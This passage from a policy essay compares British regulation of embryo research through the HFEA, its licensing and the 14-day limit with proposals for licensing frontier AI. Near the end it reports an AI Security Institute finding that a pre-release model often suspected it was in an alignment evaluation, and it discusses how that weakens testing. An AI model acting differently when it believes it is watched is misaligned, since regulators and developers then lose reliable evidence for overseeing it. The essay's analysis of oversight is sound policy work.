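|---|---|---|
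| EU AI Act | Calculations used to train a model, with a threshold of 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) | The developer, which must notify the European Commission |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Calculations used to train a model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ | The developer |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Nothing yet; it proposes bans on certain uses and behaviours | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic's own threshold | How much AI speeds up the company's progress, observed or expected | Anthropic |

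A compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of calculation used in training, is the closest AI equivalent to the 14-day limit. A laboratory must stop at 14 days, but a developer that crosses the European threshold may continue, with extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks. In California, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

The LawAI paper's example is an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, which used the same figure as California. The paper predicts that any such threshold will soon fail in two ways. More and more ordinary models will cross it as computing power gets cheaper, and capable models will be able to stay below it as better training methods reduce the computation they need. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

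Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁵ calculations to produce today, and the requirement halves every year. After two years it takes 10²⁵, and from then on a developer can produce it without crossing the European threshold. A developer can already produce it today without crossing the Californian threshold.

American export controls on supercomputers failed in a similar way. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. It raised the figure six times, to 85 billion in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept this measure until 2006.

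LawAI recommends frequent review, quick updates and a clear statement of purpose in the law. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, and California's Department of Technology must advise on updates every year. But the 14-day limit reassured MPs in 1990 partly because only Parliament could change it. A threshold that officials revise every year cannot offer that reassurance, but if only a legislature could revise it, it would probably be out of date for much of its life.

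The Global Call for AI Red Lines comes closer to the moral purpose of the Warnock limit. More than 200 public figures backed it at its launch in September 2025, and it asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. One suggestion is a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Most people would understand the aim, but "significantly" is the sort of vague word that Warnock wanted to keep out of a criminal law.

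Even a more precise phrase can leave a gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Verity Harding offers as a model for governing AI, banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". According to the LawAI paper, the Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, and so did not break the treaty.

Anthropic's threshold has the opposite strength, because it can apply before the danger arrives. In November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market flotation, the company said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had seen its current models do. A rule that required proof might take effect too late, so this is sensible for a cautious company. But an expectation is even easier to dispute than a stage of development, and Anthropic itself sets the threshold, judges whether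 it has been met and can rewrite it.

Outside checking has so far been limited. METR, the evaluator that estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, had access to internal data and concluded that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion but cannot check it the way an inspector checks the dates in a laboratory's records.

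## The licensing authority: how the rules are enforced and revised

British embryologists accepted licences and inspection visits five years before any law required them. In February 1985, MPs voted for the first time for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research. A month later, the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority as a stopgap until Parliament could legislate.

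### Licensing before the law

AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, a catalogue entry for the body's papers, describes how licensing worked. A research centre submitted a specific proposal, and members of the authority normally visited before deciding whether to grant a licence. Clinics needed a separate licence to offer fertility treatment. The scheme was cheap enough that a minister told MPs in Hansard (1985) the MRC would pay for it out of its existing grant, and Hansard (1986) gives the first year's cost as £82,000.

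The authority could refuse a licence, and the MRC could refuse to fund a researcher who didn't have one. Otherwise, the scheme depended on voluntary cooperation. A private clinic that carried on without a licence broke no law, and the authority had no legal right to enter its laboratory or read its records. Researchers probably cooperated because they feared that, after the 1985 vote, a single scandal might give Powell's supporters the ban they wanted.

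In 1987 ministers proposed a statutory authority over all treatment and research, according to The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in fertility clinics, says that creating the HFEA was crucial to passing the 1990 Act because the authority offered a way to hold scientists publicly accountable.

### A gene-editing project under licence

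In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit the genes of human embryos as part of renewing her research licence, R0162. Four members of the Licence Committee considered the request on 14 January 2016, as HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) records. Andy Greenfield, a geneticist, chaired the meeting, and Lee Rayfield, a bishop, was his deputy.

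The Act allows a licence only if the research is necessary or desirable for a purpose on a statutory list, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. Niakan wanted to know which genes an embryo needs in its first days, which fits the list because Parliament added knowledge of embryo development in 2001. The committee also had to be satisfied that the project needed human embryos. According to The Independent, it accepted that mouse embryos had proved too different to answer the question.

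The committee approved the project but barred any gene editing until a research ethics committee had also agreed. The HFEA pointed out in its announcement that transferring the embryos to a woman would be illegal.

Two later papers from work under this licence describe how donation worked in practice. *Suppression of ERK signalling promotes pluripotent epiblast in the human blastocyst* (2025) reports that couples who donated spare embryos could have counselling first and were told that the researchers would stop every experiment before 14 days. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (2026) reports that clinic staff with no part in the research obtained the consent. Nobody was paid for spare embryos, but egg donors who were not patients received £500 per donation cycle.

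The laboratory must keep records in the form the HFEA specifies, and it cannot pass an embryo donated for one project to another. Inspectors can check compliance with both rules. Anyone who does embryo research without a licence faces up to two years in prison, and anyone who keeps an embryo past the 14-day limit faces up to ten.

### Who decides, and how often they punish anyone

The HFEA has a 14-member board. The Act bars anyone who is or has been a doctor, an embryo researcher or a funder of embryo research from serving as chair or deputy chair. People with those backgrounds must make up at least a third but less than half of the other members. Nine of the 13 members present at the board's March 2026 meeting were lay people, according to the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026).

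Warnock thought that opponents of embryo research would not trust a doctor to chair her inquiry, and the same reasoning applies to the chair of a permanent regulator. Baroness Deech, a lawyer who once chaired the HFEA, told the Lords that she had warned her recruiters that her school had not even taught the facts of life (Hansard, *Fertility Treatment Regulation*, 2026). She said this turned out not to matter because the job was to explain the science and its ethical problems in language everyone could understand.

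Research is a small part of the HFEA's licensing work. Papers published with the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 21 January 2026* (2026) list 25 research licences at the end of 2025, out of 142 licences in total. The HFEA received one application for a new research licence in 2024 and one in 2025. All 25 licences ran for the maximum of three years, which suggests that inspectors had no serious worries, since the HFEA shortens licences for centres with a poor record. It did not suspend or revoke any licence in 2025, and nobody appealed.

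Fertility clinics provide more evidence of enforcement. The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) reports 88 inspections, which found 131 breaches of the rules at centres that treat patients or store eggs, sperm and embryos. Inspectors graded six of these as critical. A separate committee reads the inspectors' report and rules on the licence. In the toughest recent case, the HFEA suspended a clinic's licence in March 2024 after serious incidents. BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident* reports that the HFEA lifted the suspension that August, once the clinic had corrected the problems.

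### How Parliament keeps the rules up to date

Some parts of the scheme are much easier to change than others:

| Rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Act itself | Parliament, by passing another Act | The 14-day limit |
| Regulations under the Act | Ministers, if both Houses approve | Research purposes (2001), mitochondrial donation (2015) |
| Code of Practice | The HFEA, with a minister's approval | Guidance to clinics and laboratories |
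| Conditions on one licence | The HFEA | Ethics approval for Niakan's project |

The 1990 Act listed five purposes for embryo research, all related to reproduction or inherited disease. By 2001 scientists hoped to use stem cells from embryos to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, so Parliament added research into embryo development and into serious diseases and their treatment.

In 2005 the Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted local ethics committees to approve projects under a national regulator's supervision. The UK Government's *Human Reproductive Technologies and the Law* (2005) rejected this proposal because ministers doubted that local bodies would have the expertise or decide consistently. Ministers also insisted that Parliament should keep choosing the permitted purposes.

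The 2008 Act widened the legal definition of an embryo, allowed research on embryos that mix human and animal material, and recognised same-sex couples as parents. It also let ministers introduce regulations on mitochondrial disease, which a mother can pass to her children through her eggs. Mitochondrial donation replaces her faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, with a donor's. Parliament approved the treatment in 2015, but the HFEA still decides each patient's case. It approved three in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026).

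The regulator has been less secure than its rules. Ministers once planned to merge it into a new body, the Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos, but dropped the idea. *Time line in HFEA developments and regulatory challenges* (Agrawal, Burt and Homburg, 2013) still described growing uncertainty about its future.

The HFEA now wants a new Act, mainly because its powers are too blunt. It can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence, or attach conditions to it, but it cannot fine anyone. Closing a clinic harms patients who are partway through treatment. For lesser failings, the Licence Committee therefore orders extra inspections or delays a renewal until the clinic has fixed the problems.

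The Act also does not cover some fertility businesses. Apricity, an online company that arranged treatment but held no HFEA licence, closed in December 2024, and some patients reported losing thousands of pounds. The HFEA could not intervene because the Act covers activities such as creating and storing embryos, not the related booking and advice. The government made no progress on a new Act in 2025–26.

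### Did regulation help the science?

Verity Harding's claim that clear rules encouraged investment is hard to test, because Britain also had Robert Edwards, strong universities and public research money. Sarah Devaney, a law professor who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the 14-day rule, supports a version of the claim. Her *Regulate to Innovate* (2026) credits clear boundaries, an experienced regulator and criminal penalties with keeping the framework in place for nearly four decades. But the framework's survival doesn't show that it produced more science than the alternatives would have.

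Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in December 1990, six weeks after the British Act became law. The German Act is just as clear, and makes it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose except its own preservation. Niakan could not have done her experiments there. German scientists cannot derive stem cells from embryos either, and may import only cell lines made before a fixed date. Clarity alone therefore did not help the science, and British researchers benefited because their law allowed the work.

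The United States has no national licensing system. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but no federal statute regulates privately funded work. American researchers still isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and the Rockefeller team kept pace with the Cambridge team in 2016. This record offers little support for the claim that laboratory science needs a licensing authority like the HFEA.

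The case for licensing is stronger in treatment. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering treatments that make heritable changes to embryos, which rules out mitochondrial donation. British doctors could offer it legally, and by July 2025 a team in Newcastle had reported eight births. The numbers are tiny, but the licensing system gave British patients a treatment that American patients could not have.

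Regulation can also slow research. Australia has a 14-day limit and a national licensing committee much like Britain's. In June 2020 researchers there told the committee they had made embryo models from reprogrammed adult cells, and it halted further experiments while it decided whether the models were legally embryos. It decided they were, and issued the first licence in October 2022, according to *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells*. The licence allowed up to 117,010 models.

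In the Lords debate that Deech opened, Lord Winston, who led the Hammersmith team that pioneered embryo testing, said that HFEA inspectors had called his laboratory the best they had ever visited. A year later, he said, a different group criticised it severely, although nothing had changed, and his colleague Kate Hardy gave up embryo research as a result. This is one aggrieved scientist's account, but it is more specific than most claims about regulation and innovation because it identifies a researcher and the decision she made.

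Fear of a ban may have helped British science as much as the licences did. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) examines why doctors took 22 years to apply embryo testing to human patients after it was first demonstrated in rabbits in 1968. It finds little serious interest until 1986. Powell opposed embryo research but approved of testing embryos for disease, so defenders of the research argued that it would make testing possible. Powell demanded to see such projects, and scientists started them.

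Much of the private investment has gone into clinics. Companies owned 71 of the 107 licensed treatment clinics in 2024/25, up from 62 three years earlier. Regulation did not deter these investors, but patients pay for most IVF in Britain themselves, and that demand alone gives investors enough reason to buy clinics.

### What a licence for frontier AI would cover

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body, but Congress did not create one.

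A licence to train a model would be the closest equivalent to Niakan's, because the regulator would decide before the work began. But the committee that approved her licence knew how an embryo develops in 14 days, while developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. A licence to release a model would come after training, when the regulator could test the model. It would not cover the weeks or months when a company uses a new model internally, or the theft of the model during that time.

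In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes that Britain keep regulating AI at the point of use but add a regulator for the most powerful models, with compulsory testing before release. Ritchie compares this with car law, which covers both how people drive and whether the manufacturer fits seat belts. Only the developer can make a model harder to misuse, so it is simpler to ask the developer once than thousands of businesses that use it.

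The AI Security Institute cannot make a company submit a model or fix a fault. Some people fear that companies would tell the institute less if a regulator might act on what they told it. Ritchie would therefore keep the institute and the regulator separate and limit what they share. The HFEA similarly divides its work between inspectors and committees, but it can enter a laboratory whether or not the laboratory trusts it.

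### Where the comparison with clinics breaks down

The HFEA supervises 134 centres with a staff of fewer than 90, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than centres, so their number would not be a problem for a British regulator. But the centres all have premises in the United Kingdom, while most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not stop a company from training it abroad.

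Britain depends on others even for access to AI models. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, and chose which organisations could use it first. Ritchie adds that the US government later blocked people outside America from using Fable, another Anthropic model, after its release, and that British ministers had no say in either decision.

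An AI regulator would also have to work faster. Niakan waited about four months for a decision, and the HFEA now receives one new research application a year. The AI Security Institute has tested roughly one model a month since it began. Revoking a licence would also be harder, because withdrawing a model that hospitals and government departments relied on could do more harm than closing a fertility clinic. The regulator would therefore need fines and partial restrictions from the start.

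Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the power to revoke further. The HFEA can stop a clinic's work by suspending its licence, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), thousands of people may hold copies. A regulator could refuse permission before publication, but only to a developer in its jurisdiction.

Competition between countries matters more for some dangers than for others. If a foreign model helped someone create a pandemic, Britain would gain little from having banned it. Ritchie accepts this, but points out that a national rule can still work against a model that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children. In the June 2026 debate in Hansard, a peer who opposed a single AI regulator worried about competition between companies, since new ones often can't afford the compliance departments that large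 ones can. He preferred common rules agreed with the United States.

The hardest problem for a licence based on testing is that models can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in the test much weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model would behave worse.

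Clinics can also behave better than usual when inspectors visit. The HFEA made five unannounced inspections in 2024/25, and it can read records made on ordinary days. Surprise tests are little use if a model treats nearly every interaction as a possible test. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on compulsory reports of incidents in real use. British clinics reported 792 incidents that year, and the HFEA treats frequent reporting as a sign of a responsible clinic. An AI regulator would need to do the same, or companies would have a reason to hide their failures.

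### Britain's position in late 2026

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government has since dropped the promise. In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 existing regulators asking how each would support safe innovation with AI. Their planned Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules.

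In the June debate Baroness Harding again asked for a commission like Warnock's, and the minister again did not address the idea. The minister was also asked why the government had changed its mind about legislation, and said that existing regulators understood their own sectors best. That is a reasonable argument about AI in banks or hospitals, but it does not cover the dangers that worried some peers, which arise while a company is developing a model, before any bank or hospital uses it.

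Lord Tarassenko drafted a bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, so that a future government could not simply close it, but he did not win a place in the ballot for parliamentary time. The public seems to favour going further. Another peer cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in which 89 per cent of the public supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

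Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles on AI to come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

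This order makes sense for dangers that cross borders, but it leaves the AI Security Institute dependent on companies' consent for longer. The Voluntary Licensing Authority also depended on consent, but its members knew that Parliament was going to legislate and might choose a ban, whereas AI companies in Britain have no bill to prepare for.
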